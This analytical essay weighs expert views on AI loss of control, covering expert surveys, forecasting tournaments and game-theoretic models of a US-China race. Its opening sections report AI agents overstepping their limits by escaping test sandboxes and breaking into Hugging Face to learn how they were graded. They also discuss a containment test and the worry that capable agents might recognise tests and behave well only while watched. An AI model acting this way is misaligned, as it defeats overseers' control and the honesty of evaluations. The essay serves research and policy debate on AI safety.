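Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that most AI safety researchers interpreted these incidents as a crisis for alignment that is likely to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. In the most prominent incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. These researchers think the agents pursued a goal past limits they were supposed to respect, and that more capable agents will do so more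 effectively.

LeCun blames the engineers. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that calling agents "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as human. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, accepts that no mind was at work but doesn't find that reassuring. He cites the Morris worm, a small program with no intentions that a graduate student released in 1988 and that infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, within a day.

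These interpretations conflict less than they appear to. LeCun's criticism of the leaky sandbox is mostly about how the agents could get out. The leak doesn't explain why they left, since an agent that kept to its limits would have stayed even if nothing blocked its way. His claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is also close to Russell's account of how the trouble would start, in which a machine pursues the objective it was given by means its makers never wanted. But The Batch reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help other agents, which fits LeCun's version badly.

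Kapoor and Narayanan call these events "loss-of-control incidents", but in the looser sense of the phrase. In the stricter sense, regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, whereas OpenAI was able to study what had happened and then release a new model. The incidents are good evidence that agents will sometimes cross limits to finish a task, but weak evidence that an agent would resist being brought back under control afterwards.

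OpenAI then built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the agent goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The improvement came within months and is the best recent evidence for LeCun's view that developers can train bad behaviour away.

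A score of zero does not rule out later failures. Zero failures in 300 attempts, for example, would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%, which would mean many failures for a company running a million agents. The test also resembles an incident that OpenAI already understood. If safety researchers are right that agents will learn to reason covertly, a very capable agent might recognise such a test and behave well until it ended, and so also score zero.

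### Whether people will give it the opportunity

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the strongest case that people can deny AI the opportunity to take control. They expect AI to transform the world the way electricity and the internet did, and they reject treating it as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. They argue that capability gives an AI no power until people deploy it for something important. In their view, a system would have to perform reliably on less important tasks long before anyone let it make important decisions, and one that badly misread its instructions would fail at those tasks.

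This describes hospitals and banks fairly well but AI companies less well, because the 2026 incidents happened during testing, when untrustworthy systems are supposed to fail harmlessly. A system can't demonstrate its reliability without being allowed to act, and an agent that is good at hacking can exploit a gap in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the failures came to light early and led to better tests, much as they would expect with a normal technology. In their 2026 essay on the incidents, they claim a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

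Hinton thinks no technical barrier would be enough, because an AI could influence the people guarding it: "Things more intelligent than you are going to manipulate you." Zeng, by contrast, told Sanders that loss of control depends first on whether people hand decisions to AI, and then on whether they can tell when they need to step in. AI now processes information so fast that people may not notice a risk in time. Handing over decisions is close to passive loss of control, in which nobody has to be tricked.

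Zeng also argued that 100% safe AI may be mathematically impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of proof and computation. This is a weak reason for alarm. Turing showed that no single method can predict the behaviour of every possible program, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and people fly in aircraft that nobody has proved to be 100% safe. Zeng concluded only that developers should make AI as safe as they can before going further.

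LeCun uses aircraft to argue the other way. He said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Jets are safe largely because regulators can ground them and because manufacturers spent decades learning from crashes. LeCun's confidence depends on the AI industry being similarly competent, but he also says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He calls the incidents of 2026 "totally preventable", yet several of the world's leading AI companies failed to prevent them.

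Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University who joined Zeng at the Sanders event, doubts that governments will supply what the companies lack. He said that AI changes much faster than the rules for it and that international efforts so far have been fragmented. He named geopolitical rivalry and "the great uncertainty involved in AI risks" as causes, so he evidently thinks uncertainty about the size of the danger already holds back cooperation. But he also plainly stated the premise of shared-fate deterrence: "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

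### Which disputes evidence can settle in time

None of the leading figures on either side changed position in 2026. LeCun dismissed the danger after the incidents, as he had before them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng, the computer scientist behind The Batch, made the same argument in 2026 that he had made to a US Senate forum in 2023, and called the warnings a publicity wave meant to shape regulation. Zeng still holds that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

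Bengio's warnings became more urgent. In February, the report he chairs found that AI was well short of what loss of control would require. In September, he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). He may have changed his estimate over the summer, or he may have meant that society is failing to steer the technology. An official who relies on newspapers can't easily tell which explanation is right.

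The experts who changed their views were forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can fully replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. METR's estimates could show the forecasters to be wrong because they had given dates and probabilities, whereas people who dismiss the danger as "science fiction" make no dated prediction that a benchmark score could contradict.

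Ng's objection can't be tested in that way either, because it concerns the motives of the people giving the warnings. Companies might well exaggerate the danger to influence regulation, but it could still be real. The charge also fits Bengio poorly, as he is a university professor. Ng's objection could still matter between states, because it gives Beijing one more reason to doubt that American warnings are sincere.

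Disputes about capability are the easiest to settle, because researchers can set a task and see whether an AI completes it. But they are getting harder to settle as the tasks get longer and success becomes a matter of opinion. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Still, researchers will probably find out within a year or two whether AI can carry out a long technical project.

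The dispute about tendency concerns how AI would behave once it was capable enough to escape. No such system exists to test, so researchers can only extrapolate from weaker ones. Better AI will cross limits less often if today's AI does so out of clumsiness, but more often if it does so because crossing them works. The fall from 48% to zero in OpenAI's figures supports the first explanation for one kind of misbehaviour. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, decisive evidence may arrive at about the same time as AI capable of escape.

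Experts may never be able to settle from experience whether society can keep AI contained, because governments respond to their forecasts. If governments believe Bengio and impose strict controls, a safe decade will look like proof that LeCun was right, even if the controls are what prevented a disaster.

No amount of evidence would settle some disagreements, because the people involved have different disasters in mind. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes the risk from superintelligence as "existential". Yang and colleagues mean chiefly that superintelligence would transform the way human beings exist, as people come to live in symbiosis with intelligent machines, though an American reader would take the word to mean extinction. They propose a kind of ethical contract between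 humans and AI in response. American officials who cited the report as proof that Chinese scholars share their fears would be largely mistaken.

So the evidence has moved furthest on capability, which gives governments reasons both for and against restraint. A government that learns AI will soon be able to do months of expert work has more reason to fear losing control of it, but also more reason to want to get it first and to worry that a rival will. To judge which fear should weigh more, the two governments would need evidence about tendency or opportunity, the kinds of evidence they are least likely to have in time.

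## How far apart experts are, from surveys and signed statements

Quoting two famous scientists, such as LeCun and Bengio, doesn't show a government what most AI researchers think. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to find out by emailing a survey to about 18,500 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% (2,778 people) replied, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results.

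Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 experts for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. At least a quarter answered 19% or more.

### How much depends on the question

A second random group of 661 people answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. This is close to what the joint reports mean by loss of control, except that it also requires a disaster. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%, but the narrower event can't be more likely, because any disaster that follows from losing control of AI is also a disaster that AI causes. The wording probably explains the increase, since a specific story is easier to picture than a general category.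 Across all versions of the extinction question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

Question wording can change estimates by much more than that. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and are probably harder to sway, but the difference between 5% and 10% is still too small to rely on much.

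Most people didn't answer the emailed survey invitation. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich declined because he objected to the survey's framing. If many doubters did the same, the published estimates are too high. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping their invitation vague and offering $50, and they found no evidence of a bias large enough to change the results much.

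In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection, that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for their other concerns. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take a different survey. The response rate was 7.6%, and they analysed 4,260 of the replies. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% wrote about existential risk, while 11% wrote about malicious use and 9% about misinformation.

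This result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier survey, because a person's top worry reveals little about the odds they would give. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and a flood of AI-made fraud at 95% could sensibly answer "fraud". Responsible AI UK's commentary on the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human aims. Answers also varied with beliefs about capability. Among researchers who think human-level AI is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who think it isn't.

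Both surveys predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that results from a 2024 wave should be out soon. Those answers would also predate the incidents.

A more recent study shows how much experts' estimates depend on the event they are asked about. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. About 20% of the people whose invitations the researchers could track took part. Between rounds, the specialists read one another's reasons and could change their answers. On average, they gave a 17% chance that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies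 carried on as before, and 9% if they took cost-effective precautions.

These figures are higher than the 5% median for extinction, even though they cover only five years. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses (which a single very bad hurricane can cause), or comparable damage to something like democracy. The panel also consisted of people who work on AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. Yet after three rounds of reading each other's reasons, the panelists still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

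### Whether the doubters have missed the arguments

Sceptics may doubt the danger because they haven't met the arguments for it, which would be encouraging for anyone who hopes to end the dispute. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tests this idea. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. About 10% answered, and the final sample was 111.

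Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other expect advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with drives towards self-preservation and control.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with its premises. The main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, as in Russell's machine that resists being switched off. In the survey, 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard of it but knew no more. Field's abstract misreports the 21% as the share who had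 heard of it at all. Respondents who knew the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

But the correlation was only 0.23 in size, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Part of that 5% probably comes from a handful of AI safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field reached through a fellowship in the subject. They may well know the vocabulary because they already took the danger seriously. Besides, 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, so many accepted the idea without knowing its name. Field also had respondents read a short text, usually a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions barely changed.

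Newcomers seem easier to persuade than experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a Harvard audience that heard Soares present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to prove anything, and everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Still, people who already knew the arguments may well have learned little from hearing them again.

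### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best test of whether argument can close the gap, a 2022 tournament that brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Hadshar, who worked on the project, reports that the experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%.

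In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then looked for the cause of such differences. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that left the human population tiny or destitute for a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

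The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from persuasion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of it. One of the best tests the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

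The two groups differed much more about how quickly the world can change. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. They nearly agreed about the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, putting it at 30% and 40%. A government that plans a few decades ahead could find the sceptics' timetable reassuring.

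Rosenberg and colleagues also found that both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. If scientists in rival countries respond the same way, a Chinese doubter who came to fear loss of control might persuade other Chinese doubters more than another warning from Bengio would. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the researchers also wonder whether personality contributes to the disagreement, since the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines.

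The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because of their opposing views, so it can't show how many experts hold each view. It also took place three years before the incidents of 2026. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, so they might be more worried now.

### What a standing panel adds

The institute now surveys a larger group repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the experts came to agree, their shared forecast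 would probably still cover a wide range.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate as 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

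Experts therefore disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected warning events to lead to protective rules first.

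Readers can also misunderstand what a panel was asked. The institute first reported a result about "rapid" progress by 2030 as the probability that it would happen. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP* explains that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say progress had been rapid. Their average answer was 23%, and the institute corrected its report. A briefing that cited the original version would have misstated the experts' forecast.

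| Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Worried group, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | AI causes extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | Median 20% |
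| Sceptical group, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | The same | 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Risk specialists, Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Misaligned AI causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | Mean 17%, or 9% with precautions |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
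| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from asking about different events. The same panel gives a 62% chance of a disaster that kills 50 people and a 10% or lower chance of one that kills hundreds of millions. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked both of their groups about one carefully defined event, the answers still differed by a factor of more than 150, so clearer questions would remove a lot of confusion but would not settle the debate.

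### What Chinese researchers think

There seems to be no published survey of how likely AI researchers in China think loss of control is. The nearest evidence comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which people who took their first degree in Asia gave a median extinction estimate of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. That is mild evidence against the idea that only Westerners worry. But Asia includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many researchers who studied in China now work in America.

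Other surveys include too few people in China, or don't report their answers separately. O'Donovan and colleagues received answers from roughly 300 people who worked in China, all of whom had published in English and answered in English. They compared answers by gender, employer and attitude, and checked whether British researchers stood out, but they give no separate results for China. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, 79% of the specialists came from Europe or North America.

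There is better survey data on Chinese students. Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024) reports the views of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, in April 2024. About 80% thought that AI would do more good than harm, and 61% believed it would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Existential risk came third among the students' worries about AI, behind surveillance and misinformation, but they ranked AI last when comparing it with other possible threats to humanity's existence. These answers are weak evidence of what the scientists who now advise ministers think, though some of the students may take on that role one day.

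Chinese scientists do discuss the danger. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects statements from leading figures at the same two universities, and its author finds it "quite silly" to assume that no such conversation exists. But quotations from individuals can't show how many of their colleagues agree.

The gap matters because common belief requires each government to judge what the other's experts think. Chinese officials can read thousands of survey answers to learn how worried Western researchers are, while American officials have only a few speeches and signatures from Chinese researchers, mostly from people who chose to speak to foreigners.

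Some Chinese analysts see self-interest in American warnings. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, argues that uncertainty turns the assessment of AI risk into "strategic gamesmanship". On this account, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling that risk. A survey asking researchers in both countries the same question, in English and Chinese, would be cheap and would give each side evidence that is harder to dismiss. It would need careful translation, because even small changes in English wording can shift the answers considerably.

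### Signatures without a denominator

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Kestin and Soares, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Zeng Yi signed both the statement and a letter from earlier that year calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

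A list like this shows that some serious people hold a view, but not what share of experts agree. If 500 of the 18,500 authors whom Grace and colleagues emailed had signed, they would make up under 3% of that group, and the rest might have agreed with the statement, disagreed with it or never heard of it.

Pollsters have since asked groups of known size whether they agree with the same sentence. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Among the audience at their own talk, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterward. None of these groups was a sample of AI researchers, but the range shows that we can learn little from a count of supporters about people who weren't asked.

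The chief executives' signatures are also weak evidence of restraint, since all three companies went on to build much more capable models. An official in Beijing could reasonably infer that an American may sincerely fear extinction from AI and still race to build it.

In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a more demanding statement from the Future of Life Institute, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The ban would last as long as experts were divided about safety, although such disagreement usually delays restrictions. The list has the same weakness as the one from 2023, and it also mixes scientists with celebrities, whose signatures are evidence of public interest,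 not expert opinion.

### Agreement that the danger deserves attention

Experts agree much more about whether to take the danger seriously than about how likely it is. In Field's survey, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract rounds this to 78%), while 43% said that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate the risk of a nuclear accident and still want engineers to worry about it.

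Hadshar reports that both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI should be a priority for resources, although their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. One sceptic in the later study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity.

More researchers want AI safety to get higher priority than want AI progress to slow down. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Grace and colleagues also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. A government that wants scientific backing for more safety research can count on many of the researchers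 who doubt the danger, but it will find researchers almost evenly split on whether to slow down.

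## How much belief restraint would require, in a simple model

A government deciding whether to race has to weigh the probability of catastrophe against the benefits of winning and the harm of coming second. A simple model shows how high that probability must be before restraint becomes the better choice. The model's payoffs are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured how Washington or Beijing would value these outcomes.

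Two states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10 points. If one races alone and keeps control of its AI, it gets 50 and the other gets −50. If both race and neither loses control, their efforts cancel out and each gets 0. If either state loses control, both get −1,000.

The probability of that catastrophe is p if one state races, 1.6p if both do, and zero if neither does. The multiplier of 1.6 is a guess. It would be 1 if a second project added no danger and nearly 2 if the two projects carried equal, independent risks.

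### Three ranges of danger

Suppose the rival holds back. Holding back as well is worth 10, while racing is worth

50(1 − p) − 1,000p = 50 − 1,050p

Racing is better as long as this exceeds 10, so p has to be below 40/1,050, or about 3.8%.

If the rival races, holding back is worth −50(1 − p) − 1,000p, or −50 − 950p, and racing is worth −1,600p. Racing is better when 650p is less than 50, which means p is below about 7.7%.

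Each of these limits is a threshold probability of catastrophe, above which a state does better by restraint than by racing. There are two because the threshold depends on what the rival does.

When p is below 3.8%, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than if both had held back. At p = 2%, each state can expect −32 if both race and 10 if both hold back. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the same structure in the familiar argument that if we don't build it, they will. When p is above 7.7%, a state does better by holding back whatever its rival does, even though it may be left behind.

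Between the two limits, the best choice depends on the rival. At p = 5%, the expected payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −97.5 |
| Race | −2.5 | −80 |

This is an assurance game, like Ann and Ben's on the ice: each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Compared with racing, a state that holds back gains 12.5 points if its rival also holds back and loses 17.5 points if its rival races. If q is the state's confidence that its rival will hold back, holding back breaks even when 12.5q = 17.5(1 − q), or when q is about 58%.

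For any p in the middle range, the confidence a state needs is

q = (50 − 650p) / (10 + 400p)

This falls steeply, from 92% when p is 4% to 32% when p is 6% and 12% when p is 7%. A state that becomes slightly more afraid of the technology therefore needs much less trust in its rival.

### What moves the limits

| Change to the assumptions | Racing always better below | Holding back always better above | Confidence needed at p = 5% |
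|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 7.7% | 58% |
| Catastrophe costs 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% | None |
| Catastrophe costs 200 | 16% | 29% | No amount is enough |
| Being left behind costs 500 | 3.8% | 45% | 97% |
| A second racer adds no danger | 3.8% | Never | 79% |

Both limits fall almost in proportion to how bad a government thinks catastrophe would be. A government that thought extinction 200 times as bad as winning is good would hold back at a risk of less than 1%, while one that saw loss of control as a very bad industrial accident might race at 15%. Two governments could therefore agree exactly about the science and still disagree about whether to race. Because the limits depend so heavily on this judgment, the figures of 3.8% and 7.7% are no guide to real policy.

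A large enough prize removes the assurance game. If racing alone were worth 200 points, the first limit would rise to about 16% while the second stayed at 7.7%. For any p between them, each state would want to race if its rival held back and hold back if its rival raced, which game theorists call chicken. Trust is harmful in this game because a state confident that its rival will hold back would race.

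*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives another reason to look at the prize. Its model compares an ordinary race with two partial fixes. The probability of catastrophe would be 33% if each racer counted the harm it might do to the others but still competed for the prize, and 12% if the competition for the prize disappeared but each racer still ignored that harm.

The 50-point prize for racing alone also depends on nobody noticing in time to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state that breaks an agreement, and suggests that if the other side detects the breach quickly, the violator's chance of winning might be close to 50%. In the illustrative model, instant detection would turn a lone race into a joint one, which is worth at most 0 points. Mutual restraint is worth 10, so it would be the better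 choice even if p is zero. Very good monitoring could therefore make up for a lack of belief in the danger, provided both states prefer no race to one they might not win.

### Turning many estimates into one

The model needs a single value of p, but scientists' estimates vary widely. Suppose half the experts say 0.1% and half say 20%, which is close to the final estimates of the two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. The plain average is about 10%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are about 0.001 to 1 and 0.25 to 1, and the square root of their product is 0.0158 to 1, or a probability of about 1.6%.

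With the original payoffs, a state should hold back at 10% and race at 1.6%, whatever its rival does. The same expert opinions support opposite policies, depending on how they are combined. The median doesn't help, since adding one expert to either camp would move it to 0.1% or 20%.

Which method is better depends on why the experts disagree. If a government thinks one camp is right about how AI works but doesn't know which, it should use the plain average. The payoffs change in proportion to p, so an even chance that p is 0.1% or 20% has the same expected payoff as a certain p of 10.05%. The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts are trying to measure the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The two clusters of opinion in Field's survey look more like rival theories than like measurement error, which favours the plain average, and so restraint.

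But the plain average barely depends on how confident the doubters are, which is a serious weakness. If they said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the average would still be 10%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.16%. A doubter could reasonably complain that the worried camp decides the result by naming a large number.

The number of experts who must be worried to justify restraint also depends on how their estimates are combined. If every expert says either 0.1% or 20%, the plain average passes 3.8% once 19% of them give the higher figure and 7.7% once 38% do, so a worried minority is enough. With the geometric mean, the shares rise to 67% and 80%, so restraint requires a large majority.

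Real estimates raise the same problem. The 5% median and 16.2% mean from Grace and colleagues' survey fall on either side of the upper limit. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15% risk from racing. They acknowledge that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but argue that catastrophes short of extinction are more likely. That choice is defensible, but an adviser who wanted a lower number could defend one too. None of these figures is exactly p, because each depends on the precautions the experts expected.

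A government may well choose experts whose views suit it, and it can do so without lying. Someone has to decide who counts as an expert, and a panel with few worried members will produce a low estimate of the risk by any method. Leaders who have already paid for a large AI project would find that estimate convenient, since the contracts and prestige arrive while they are in office. They will look wise if the experts who doubt the danger are right, and they may never be blamed if those experts are wrong, because the disaster could leave no survivors.

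The same government has a reason to quote the worried experts abroad. In the model, a racing state always does better if its rival holds back. At p = 2%, it can expect 29 points against a restrained rival and −32 against a racing one. A state that intends to race would therefore still want its rival to be frightened, so expressions of alarm prove little by themselves.

### What published models add

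Most published models describe the race in more detail and lead to related conclusions. An early paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner took, the more likely it is to avoid disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e measures the enmity between teams.

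Suppose two teams have the maximum enmity (e = 1), neither knows how capable it is, and skimping on precautions can make up for any lack of skill. The formula gives a 50% chance of disaster, which falls to zero if the enmity is halved. If the teams remain at maximum enmity but learn their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, cuts its precautions.

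At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. That assumption matters a lot, because it leaves teams little reason to be careful. Hostility also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states will deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. They contrast this with races between highly adversarial states. In the illustrative model, hostility would mean a greater loss from being left behind, and raising that loss from 50 to 500 raises the confidence a state needs at p = 5% from 58% to 97%.

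Katzke and Futerman are much more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*. They call the assurance game a trust dilemma and give it sample payoffs of 10 each if both states cooperate and 1 each if neither does. A state that defects alone gets 2, and the state it betrays gets 0. With those numbers, a state needs to be only 11% confident that its rival will cooperate. They conclude that even far from perfect inspection could be good enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

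They also describe a case in which a state would race despite the danger. In it, American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either ruin or Chinese domination. If they consider ruin and Chinese domination equally bad, they will race, because 10% is less than 20%. They would hold back only if they were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. The difference between 11% and 90% comes entirely from the payoffs, and a survey of AI researchers could not show which figure is closer to the truth.

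For RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the question to one inequality. The country that develops the AI first gets A and the other gets B. A country that proceeds carefully while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

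(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in an assurance game if c is larger. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16, so a catastrophe costing 1,000 would need a probability of more than 1.6% to make restraint stable.

Abraham and colleagues find no range in which holding back is best regardless of what the rival does. They assume that one accelerating country creates all of the danger and a second adds none, so a country facing an accelerating rival might as well accelerate too. They mention that dropping this assumption would change the strategies. In a version of the model with many rounds, cooperation is easier if careful development brings large benefits along the way and the decisive breakthrough is unlikely to come soon. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), also at RAND, adds existential risks that accumulate over time and finds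 that they could create conditions for cooperation.

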